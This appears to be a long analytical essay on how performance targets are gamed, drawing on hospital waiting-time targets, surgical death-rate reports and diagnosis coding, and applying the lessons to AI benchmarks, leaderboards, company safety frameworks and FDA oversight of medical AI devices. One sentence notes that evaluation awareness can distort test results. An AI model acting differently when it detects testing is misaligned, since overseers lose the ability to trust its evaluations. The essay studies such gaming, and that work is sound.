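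Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research rested partly on a forecast rather than on observations of current models. It is reasonable to allow this because a company that waited for proof would always be responding to conditions that had since changed. METR's investigation of the acceleration took more than eleven weeks. If models were improving twice as fast as before, they would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in that time.

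However, outsiders can't check a forecast when a company announces it, and a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could forecast slower progress. Anthropic's announcement is more credible because it went against this incentive, although it appeared in a filing for investors, who may welcome fast progress. Anthropic could make later forecasts easier to trust by publishing how large a speedup it expects and by what date, so that others could compare the forecast with what happened.

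## How measures are gamed

When a number affects people's jobs or reputations, they have a reason to improve it by the easiest route. An AI company that understated a forecast to stay under a threshold would be doing what some hospitals have done with waiting times. If a government tells hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, a hospital can meet the target by treating people faster. It can also take doctors away from operations that the target doesn't cover, record patients as leaving earlier than they did, or keep new arrivals in the ambulance so that their wait isn't counted yet.

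The government wanted only faster treatment. Moving the doctors may help emergency patients, but it harms other patients. A false record helps no patient, and someone stuck in an ambulance may be worse off than before the target existed. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) lists 48 side effects of such schemes. It uses "gaming" only for changes in behaviour and "misrepresentation" for altered data, though "gaming" in the broader sense covers both.

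### Two tasks, only one of them measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why even honest people neglect unmeasured work. In their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one.

An eye doctor might spend x hours a week on new patients and y hours on follow-up appointments. Both matter, so we can model the benefit to patients as x × y. The doctor is content to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how the hospital divides them. If the hospital asks for 20 hours of each, the benefit is 400.

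The hospital then comes under pressure over its waiting list and pays a bonus of £50 for each hour with new patients. The doctor now gains:

50x − 2.5(x + y − 40)²

The second part is the doctor's cost, in pounds, of working more or less than 40 hours. It depends only on total hours, so moving an hour from follow-ups to new patients earns £50 and costs nothing. The doctor moves every follow-up hour, and y falls to 0. The doctor then works longer until another hour would cost as much as it earns, which happens when 5(x − 40) = 50, or x = 50. Measured work has risen from 20 hours to 50, but the benefit is 50 × 0 = 0.

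A bonus of £1 would also reduce follow-ups to zero. In cases like this, the employer does better to pay a flat salary.

Most doctors also care about their patients, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the doctor works exactly 40 hours and values each unit of benefit at £2.50. With the £50 bonus, the doctor would spend 30 hours on new patients and 10 on follow-ups, for a benefit of 300. With a £10 bonus, the split would be 22 and 18, for a benefit of 396. Cutting the bonus to one fifth therefore cuts the lost benefit to one twenty-fifth, from 100 to 4.

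Targets can also do good in this model. If the doctor had been spending 10 hours on new patients and 30 on follow-ups, moving 10 hours from follow-ups to new patients would have raised the benefit from 300 to 400.

Eye services in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

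### Waiting times in England

The Bristol target belonged to a system that rated each English hospital trust from zero to three stars every year from 2001 to 2005. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this "targets and terror". Bevan had helped to develop the ratings.

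The best-known target was for emergency departments to see patients and send them home or to a ward within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more patients were arriving.

Patients reported longer visits than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 trusts officially got 90% of their patients through within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said their own visit had been that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. People may misremember how long their visit lasted, so the gap is not a measure of cheating. The patients' figure also rose by eight points, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

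Bevan and Hood collected evidence of how hospitals gamed targets for emergency care. Doctors reported that managers had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their hospitals' performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, which could delay the response to other emergencies. Another target required emergency patients to be in a bed within 12 hours of admission, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

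Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. At some, suspiciously many ambulances arrived just before eight minutes and few just after. Some services also classified fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening, while others classified more than 50% that way.

The rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings, so it provides a comparison. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. False records probably can't explain a difference that large. Auditors making spot checks at 41 English trusts found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three. After checking 55 trusts, they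 concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trend. Other patients had lost out in Bristol, but nobody systematically checked how much such patients had lost across England.

### When New Zealand's hospitals began to game

In 2009 New Zealand told its hospitals to get 95% of emergency patients through their emergency departments within six hours. There were no formal penalties, but the health ministry published the results every three months, and the minister put pressure on hospitals that did badly. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits, using records of patients' stays from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with staff. The interviewer did not ask about gaming, but people at all four hospitals described it.

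One of the study's tests uses the last digit of the recorded time. Among patients who stay between 360 and 369 minutes, about one in ten should leave at exactly 360, the last minute that meets the target. In *Games People Play*, a commentary on the study, Lines (2020) notes that the share was as high as 38%. Staff may round times for innocent reasons, but the excess appeared only after the hospitals had a six-hour target.

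Interviewees said staff would scan patients out of the department on the computer while they were still there. One called this "quite unsafe" because the system no longer showed who was in the department. Staff also moved patients who were close to six hours into short-stay units, sometimes because no ward had a bed for them.

One hospital recorded 24% of its emergency patients in 2012 as leaving within 15 minutes. Most had come from a family doctor and went straight to the short-stay unit, so they never needed the emergency department, but they still counted as successes. This trick probably raised the hospital's score only slightly. The hospital reported 97.8% at the end of 2012, and if these patients made up 24% of the total then too, it would have scored about 97.1% without them.

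Patients got most of the real benefit in the first 18 months, and gaming intensified afterwards, as hospitals opened or enlarged their short-stay units. Tenbensel and colleagues blame senior managers more than front-line staff. At one of the two hospitals that gamed most, managers put heavy pressure on emergency staff and gave them few extra beds. At the other, managers invested heavily and planned the short-stay route themselves. Clinicians at a third hospital resisted some of the gaming, and it had the lowest official figure, 84.8%.

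### Antibiotics before a diagnosis

A target can also affect people it does not count. In 2004, the national standard for how soon American hospitals should give pneumonia patients their first dose of antibiotics fell from eight hours after arrival to four. The score included only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, but doctors can't be sure who those patients will be when they arrive.

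Suppose hospitals are scored on the share of pneumonia patients who get antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Of 100 people who arrive coughing and breathless, 30 have pneumonia, but the diagnosis is clear within four hours for only 20 of them. A hospital that waits for a diagnosis scores 67%, while one that gives everyone antibiotics scores 100%, and its score doesn't reflect the 70 people who took a drug they didn't need. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter et al., 2008) discusses the criticism that such a rule pressed doctors to treat patients while the diagnosis was still uncertain.

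James Welker and colleagues tested whether this happened at a hospital in Baltimore. They compared 255 patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the six months from November 2003 with 293 admitted in the same months a year later, after the change. The share of cases in which the discharging doctor agreed with the emergency doctor's diagnosis fell from 74.5% to 66.9%. The average time to the first dose fell from 167 minutes to 158, so diagnosis became less accurate without patients getting treatment much sooner. O'Reilly (2008) reported that the findings echoed many doctors' complaints. However, the study covered only one hospital, and the fall in agreement was of borderline statistical significance.

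National data were more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before hospitals had to publish their scores and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Among patients diagnosed with pneumonia, the share who got antibiotics in the emergency department rose from 70% to 78%, which looks like real improvement. High-scoring hospitals stood out mainly because all their patients saw a doctor sooner.

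The survey couldn't show whether the diagnoses were right, so wrong diagnoses might have offset missed ones. It also covered only the first two years of publication. An earlier study of hospitals paid partly by their scores did find more unnecessary antibiotic use at those with high scores, but these hospitals had volunteered for the scheme and may not have been typical. The evidence suggests that the rule distorted care in some places, but probably not nationwide. The organisations responsible for the rule extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain.

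### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

A death is harder to misrecord than a waiting time, but surgeons can lower their death rate by choosing whom they operate on. Suppose 1,000 people need a heart operation. For 800 of them, the risk of dying is 1%. The other 200 are very ill, and 10% of them will die with the operation and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 28 people die, and the surgical death rate is 2.8%. If they turn away 100 of the very ill patients, the surgical death rate falls to 2.0%, but 38 of the 1,000 people die.

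Risk adjustment only partly removes this advantage, because a surgeon who has examined the patient knows more than the database does.

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Early studies found that surgical deaths in New York then fell sharply. One found that the 30-day death rate fell 0.7 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere.

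In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested their suspicion that surgeons were turning sick patients away. They followed people who might have needed surgery as well as those who got it, using Medicare records of about 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They chose heart attack patients because a surgeon can choose who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

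One study used the cost of patients' hospital care in the previous year as a measure of how ill they had been. Between 1990 and 1994, this cost fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1% in other states. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. So the patients who got surgery in the two states were healthier than before, but heart attack patients overall were not. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

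Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. The reports raised their readmissions for heart failure by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their second heart attacks by a little under half a point. Deaths rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Healthier patients had more bypasses but benefited only slightly.

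When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, as the earlier studies had, they also found that mortality fell, by about one percentage point within a year. The fall in surgical deaths was therefore real, but it is weak evidence that heart patients as a whole were better off.

Defenders of the reports have some good arguments. Badly rated hospitals changed how they worked, and the worst-rated surgeons were more likely to stop practising. Dranove and colleagues themselves found that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have treated them better. The researchers had data for at most the first four years, so they could have missed later benefits. Only two states published such reports, so something else that happened there could explain part of the change, although the harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers compared the two states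 only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The evidence that surgeons avoided sick patients is strong, but it is still unclear whether the reports did more harm than good in the long run.

### Patients who are sicker on paper

A hospital can also lower its SMR by recording more illnesses. Suppose 110 patients die when the model predicts 100 deaths. If staff start recording every patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, the model might predict 115 deaths, and the SMR would fall from 110 to 96 with the same patients and the same care.

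The clearest figures come from Swedish primary care, where payments to clinics began to depend on the diagnoses they recorded. *Fifteen years with patient choice and free establishment in Swedish primary healthcare* (Fredriksson and Isaksson, 2022) describes one study in which recorded high blood pressure rose from 17.4% to 32.2% and cancer from 0.79% to 2.32%. Patients can't have become ill that quickly. In another study, clinics with more competitors increased their recorded diagnoses by about 3% more than clinics with fewer.

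Some of the new diagnoses were probably correct ones that doctors had not recorded before. More complete records are useful, and they improve risk adjustment if every clinic's records improve at the same rate. But the clinics with the strongest incentive will improve their records fastest, so they will seem to have the sickest patients.

### Benchmarks, frameworks and incidents

AI developers compete on benchmarks, which are mostly fixed sets of test questions, and a model does better on questions that were in its training data. Questions can end up there by accident, because developers train models on text from all over the internet. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix real bugs in popular open-source software. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models a description of each bug but not the software, and asked which file needed changing. Models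 named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for software outside the benchmark. The benchmark uses unusually famous software, which may explain some of the gap. But in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes.

Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

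Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates quality, because scores depend partly on luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so the exaggeration would be smaller. The site's operators replied that submitting more versions than rivals do isn't unfair, and they invited every developer to submit more. Their reply doesn't help a reader who wants to know how good the released model is. Meta's public entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, reached second place, while the downloadable version later came 32nd.

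Singh and colleagues also found that the largest companies received far more of the site's conversations than other companies. In their experiment, training a model on such conversations more than doubled its success rate on a test made from similar ones. That might be real improvement if the site's visitors want what other users want. But like the eye doctor, a developer who concentrates on winning votes may neglect qualities that voters can't easily judge, such as whether an answer is true.

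A company that writes its own safety framework can change the standard it must meet instead of changing its results. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that pausing would help nobody while competitors carried on.

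Neither change proves gaming. The old rules may have been unrealistic, and a company should be able to correct a bad rule. But when a company relaxes a rule just before it would constrain the company, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. They could if companies had to announce such changes several months before they took effect, or if someone outside the company had to approve them. A company that can't rewrite a threshold can still get around it, for example by keeping a model just below a legal limit on computing power.

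Companies also have some freedom to decide what counts as an incident, just as English ambulance services had some freedom to decide which calls counted as life-threatening. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the RubyGems incident out of its reports to the EU to look safer, and the EU's definition is unclear. But if customers or regulators compare companies' incident totals, every company has a reason to interpret the definition narrowly.

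### Which remedies work

Independent checks find false records. Spot checks and inspections exposed much of the gaming in England. In New Zealand, nobody checked the hospitals' data independently, and Tenbensel and colleagues think this made gaming inevitable. They recommend that officials watch for suspicious last digits and for clusters of patients just inside the limit, which costs very little. But none of this research compares hospitals that faced regular audits with similar ones that didn't, so it doesn't show how much gaming audits prevent. Checking records also doesn't help patients whom a surgeon has turned away.

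Bevan and Hood also suggest making assessment less predictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is, but not whether it is switched on or what speed will trigger it. A regulator could similarly publish its general standards while keeping the exact measure or the date of a visit secret. Bevan and Hood point out that statistical monitoring could have identified the murderer Harold Shipman from past records as early as 1988, but that a murderer could have stayed below the threshold if it had been published.

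This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. American hospitals receive unannounced inspections, and the slight fall in deaths during inspection weeks shows that staff can still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. Secret questions protect an AI benchmark from memorisation unless they leak, but evaluation awareness can still distort the result. Replacing a measure every few years might also help, since gaming in New Zealand grew the longer the target was in place, but then nobody could follow the old measure over time.

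Using several measures works well in the two-task model. If the hospital paid £50 an hour for either kind of appointment, the doctor would work 50 hours and have no reason to neglect follow-ups. Splitting those hours evenly would give a benefit of 625, compared with 400 without any bonus. But the hospital would have to measure follow-ups too. England's star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target and still missed the follow-ups in Bristol. One study found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

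It therefore seems better to add the one measure that would get worse if people gamed the first. A regulator that publishes how quickly pneumonia patients get antibiotics could also publish how many people without pneumonia get them. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is to report blocked harmless requests alongside blocked attacks. Such a check can also be reassuring, as it was when a Swedish payment scheme rewarded clinics for treating children with narrow-spectrum antibiotics, which affect fewer kinds of bacteria. The share of these drugs rose, and researchers found no sign that doctors were prescribing more antibiotics overall to improve the percentage.

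Selection is harder to hide when the measure includes everyone who might have been selected. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures just by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgeons there avoided sick patients, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the two states used less detailed data and hospitals may have paid little attention to the results. Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI leaderboards, which would limit how many versions a company can test privately and prevent it from withdrawing a score.

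The last remedy is to make less depend on the measure. Custers, Hurley and colleagues (2008), in *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*, say that putting only a small part of a hospital's income at risk minimises unintended consequences. They found little evidence on how well such schemes work, but the pneumonia studies fit the idea, since they found the unnecessary antibiotics where hospitals' pay depended on their scores. Lowering the stakes may not be enough, though, because New Zealand's hospitals gamed the target even without formal penalties.

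Lower stakes can also mean less real improvement. Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but no star ratings, and its ambulances reached only about half of life-threatening calls in time between 2001 and 2004. In England, 14 of the 17 services with comparable data reached more than 75% of these calls in time in the year to March 2005. "Corrected" times account for some of that difference, but probably not all. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* describes a similar pattern in Australia, where the effect of a four-hour target varied with how strongly each state government emphasized it.

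A new government in England later relaxed the emergency target, lowering it from 98% to 95% in 2010 and making it one of several indicators in 2011, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. *Service evaluation of ‘GP at Door’ of accident and emergency services* reports that most emergency departments have missed the target most of the time since 2016. More patients were coming, so the relaxed target may not be the main cause of the misses. But a regulator that lowers the stakes to discourage gaming should check whether patients start to wait longer.

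## Medical AI, where all three have been tried

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI medical device in 1995. Since then it has mostly judged the devices themselves, though it also spent five years on a pilot scheme that appraised the companies. It is now considering how much to rely on what happens after a device goes on sale. Most of these devices do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious spots on a scan, so each approach is easier to assess than it would be with a chatbot.

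### How a device gets clearance

About 1,450 AI devices have FDA authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle-risk class and reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two devices must be comparable in intended use, technology and test performance.

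Suppose a company has software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. It finds an older program that the FDA has cleared for the same job, then tests its own software on 500 stored scans that experts have labelled. It reports the sensitivity (the share of bleeds the software flags) and the specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it doesn't flag). If both are about as good as the older program's, the FDA can clear the software before anyone has used it on a patient.

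This is quick, and it should catch software that is plainly inaccurate. But small losses could add up when each new program is compared with the previous one. If each were one percentage point less sensitive than its predecessor, the tenth successor would be ten points less sensitive than the original.

Stored scans can also become outdated. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, starts treating older patients or follows new guidelines, the software may become less accurate without anyone altering it.

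### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a medical AI doing worse in use than its developer's tests suggested is several years old and involves a model that warned of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, offered them the model without FDA clearance, so they depended heavily on Epic's own accuracy figures.

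In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often a patient who developed sepsis had a higher risk score than one who didn't. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but they found 63%.

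At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and in 88% of those the patient did not have sepsis. Correct alerts were often of little use because staff were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model raised an alert in about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

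A hospital could choose another threshold, but fewer missed cases would mean more false alarms. The results come from one hospital, and Epic has since revised the model. Still, the check needed only records the hospital already had, and any large hospital could do the same before switching on an alarm. It would show how accurate the model was for that hospital's patients, but not whether the alerts saved lives.

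### Recalls of devices without clinical tests

If clinical testing matters, devices that didn't undergo it should have more problems later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among 950 cleared AI devices. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on past data and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Then they searched the agency's recall database.

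Sixty devices had been recalled, some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. At 2.8 times the odds, if 4% of the validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would.

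*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* examined 903 authorised devices and also found more recalls among those missing information about clinical studies. This adds only modest support, because the two studies covered largely the same devices. The American health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures of Lee and colleagues.

The association is plausible, but it doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls. Careful companies may both test their devices and build them better. A recall also requires someone to notice the fault, which is more likely when a device has many users. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may simply have more users. Twenty-seven of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical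 hazards, which probably had little to do with the AI.

### Certifying the company

In 2017 the FDA began the Pre-Cert pilot to test a different approach, in which it would appraise a software company once and then ask for less evidence about each device. Software companies change their products constantly, and reviewing each product repeatedly is slow. Nine companies took part. With a tenth, the FDA would have needed the special approval that the law requires before an agency collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations.

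Appraisers interviewed engineers, security staff, clinical experts and managers. They also collected 250 measures that the companies used to track their own performance, and sorted them into nine categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version). According to the final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), this data was more informative than written procedures alone. An appraiser learns more from seeing how many updates a company withdrew last year, and how quickly, than from reading its policy on withdrawing them.

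The FDA then tested the appraisals in device reviews. First, it took applications it had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with a detailed report or with a bare statement that the company had passed, but summaries in between raised more questions than they answered. Next, the agency planned to review new devices in the ordinary way and compare its decisions with ones based on mock applications that used the appraisals.

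This second test produced little evidence, because few of the nine companies had a suitable device. The FDA had limited the test to a route for novel devices, and any special rules it set for one of them would also have applied to competitors' equivalent products. The agency couldn't make participants hand over more than the law already required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. It had also started the appraisals without fixed criteria, so the results weren't specific enough to support a decision.

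The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and said the approach would need new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority.

Apart from the legal problem, the FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace a review of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it wasn't yet able to identify low-risk ones for which an appraisal would be enough. It thought appraisals might still shorten the rest of the review. This division is sensible because a company's bug-tracking system serves all its products, while its success with a heart monitor is weak evidence that its new cancer detector works.

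The report lists among its premises that well-run companies make safer devices, which the pilot did not establish. Inspectors in the 1960s similarly assumed that good care would follow from good equipment. To test the premise, the FDA would have had to appraise many companies and then compare their devices' faults over several years.

The radiology software company Harrison.ai proposed a narrower version of the idea in October 2025. It backed a petition to exempt certain AI devices from premarket review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar device and a robust plan for monitoring the new one, as Serebrov (2026) reports in *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*. Radiologists' representatives at RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones built on new technical approaches.

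The FDA refused in April 2026. In a letter that Carey quotes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency pointed out that a company with clearance for a device may have no experience of the processes used to develop it, for example because it bought the product from another firm. Even experience with one device might not apply to the next device.

### Approving changes in advance

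The FDA suggested that manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan instead. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. Ordinarily, a company that makes a significant change to a device after clearance has to apply again. With a plan, it describes in its original application which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

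The maker of the brain scan software might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a set of scans that the developers have never used for training, with no drop for any type of scanner. Only a version that met both requirements could go straight to hospitals. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because that is a new use.

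In effect, the FDA approves a procedure for changing the device and requires the system to pass a test before each release. This avoids a weakness of Pre-Cert, since a company's good reputation wouldn't get the 88% version released. The approval also doesn't expire with the next update.

If the plan only required each version to be nearly as good as the last, small losses in performance could add up, as they can across successive 510(k) devices. A fixed minimum standard prevents this. A company that tries 50 versions on the same test scans will find some that pass by luck, so it needs fresh scans from time to time. A plan can also only cover changes that the company foresees.

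### Proof that patients benefit

None of these checks requires a company to show that patients do better. Ayers, Desai and Smith (2024) argued in *Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Health Care by Prioritizing Patient Outcomes* that the rules should require this. Regulators expect drug companies to provide evidence that a medicine helps patients. A company cannot get a medicine approved just by being open about the ingredients or running its laboratory well. On this view, health AI should likewise have to improve something that matters to patients, such as survival or symptoms.

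Few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed trials that were unregistered or used a different product name, but not enough to change the overall finding much.

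The main objections to requiring such trials are cost and delay. Most of the 1,450 authorised devices would need far smaller trials than a Swedish trial of breast screening, which had 106,000 participants, because they would measure more common outcomes. Even so, a small company with software that measures the size of a heart chamber could hardly afford to prove that the measurement saves lives. For a device like that, it seems enough to show that the measurement is accurate, provided doctors already know how to use it.

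Delay can also harm patients, because people who go without a working device during a five-year trial lose its benefit. The trial protects them if the device doesn't work, but nobody knows in advance whether it does.

Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearance would lapse after a fixed time unless the company produced confirming data. Patients would get the device sooner, and the company would have a strong reason to finish the study. But if every hospital gets the device, no comparison group will be left. A regulator could avoid this by letting hospitals introduce the device in random order and comparing them with those still waiting.

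### The Swedish breast screening trial

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, is an example of such evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first scored the risk of cancer, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

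Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives did not rise significantly, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more breast cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them is unnecessary. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due (or within two years, for women who have had their last). These cancers tend to be aggressive, and screening exists partly to catch them earlier.

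The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

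The trial shows that AI-supported screening is about as good as standard screening or better on this measure, with much less work for radiologists. It doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* opens by saying that there were fewer cases between screenings. That is true of the women in the trial (82 compared with 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

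With about 53,000 women in each group, AI led to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing ones that a later mammogram would have found, or that would never have mattered. Early detection may still help many of these women, but it will take longer to find out how many. The reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, does not answer this, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity.

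The ultimate test would be whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, but a trial to measure that would need far more women. If one woman in 1,000 would otherwise die of the disease during the follow-up, and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, the trial would need about 1.5 million women in each group to detect the reduction reliably.

The researchers assigned women at random, so the two groups were similar (the median ages were 53.8 and 53.7) and they did not need risk adjustment. If they had compared clinics that chose to buy the software with clinics that didn't, they would have had to adjust for the women's ages, family histories and breast density, and for how good the radiologists already were.

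Randomisation can't show whether the results apply elsewhere. In countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, there is no second reading for AI to save. A Korean study in that setting, described in the same review, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, but it was not randomised and did not measure the same thing.

### Watching devices after release

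Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment in the MASAI trial and the final results, and the software may have changed since. We can only know whether a device still works if someone keeps checking it. The FDA has not settled who should do this or how.

All manufacturers must already report adverse events and run a quality system that handles complaints. Industry groups told the FDA that these controls are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The controls probably are enough for software that crashes, but they are much less suited to software that gradually misses more cancers. A woman whose cancer is missed on a mammogram has no reason to complain until she falls ill, and even then she may not connect her illness with the software.

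A single clinic would also struggle to notice a fall in sensitivity. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 80 have a cancer found at screening or within two years. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 cancers before the change and 290 after it, which would take more than three and a half years of screening for each period. Twenty clinics that pooled their data would need only about two months of screening before and after, plus the two years it takes for missed cancers to appear.

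That is a strong argument for shared monitoring. In November 2026 the safety nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals and is looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI also urged hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to switch it off. MedTech Dive reports a warning to the FDA that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor devices. The American College of Surgeons wants the companies that sell the devices to do the monitoring.

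The FDA's plans are at an early stage. It published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use in January 2025 and aims to finish it by autumn 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, welcomes the paper but notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before and has been reluctant to make them. Four months earlier, the agency had cited the limits of monitoring as a reason to refuse Harrison.ai's petition (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The trade is reasonable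 only if the monitoring exists before the device goes on sale and someone can quickly stop the device's use.

### From one use to many

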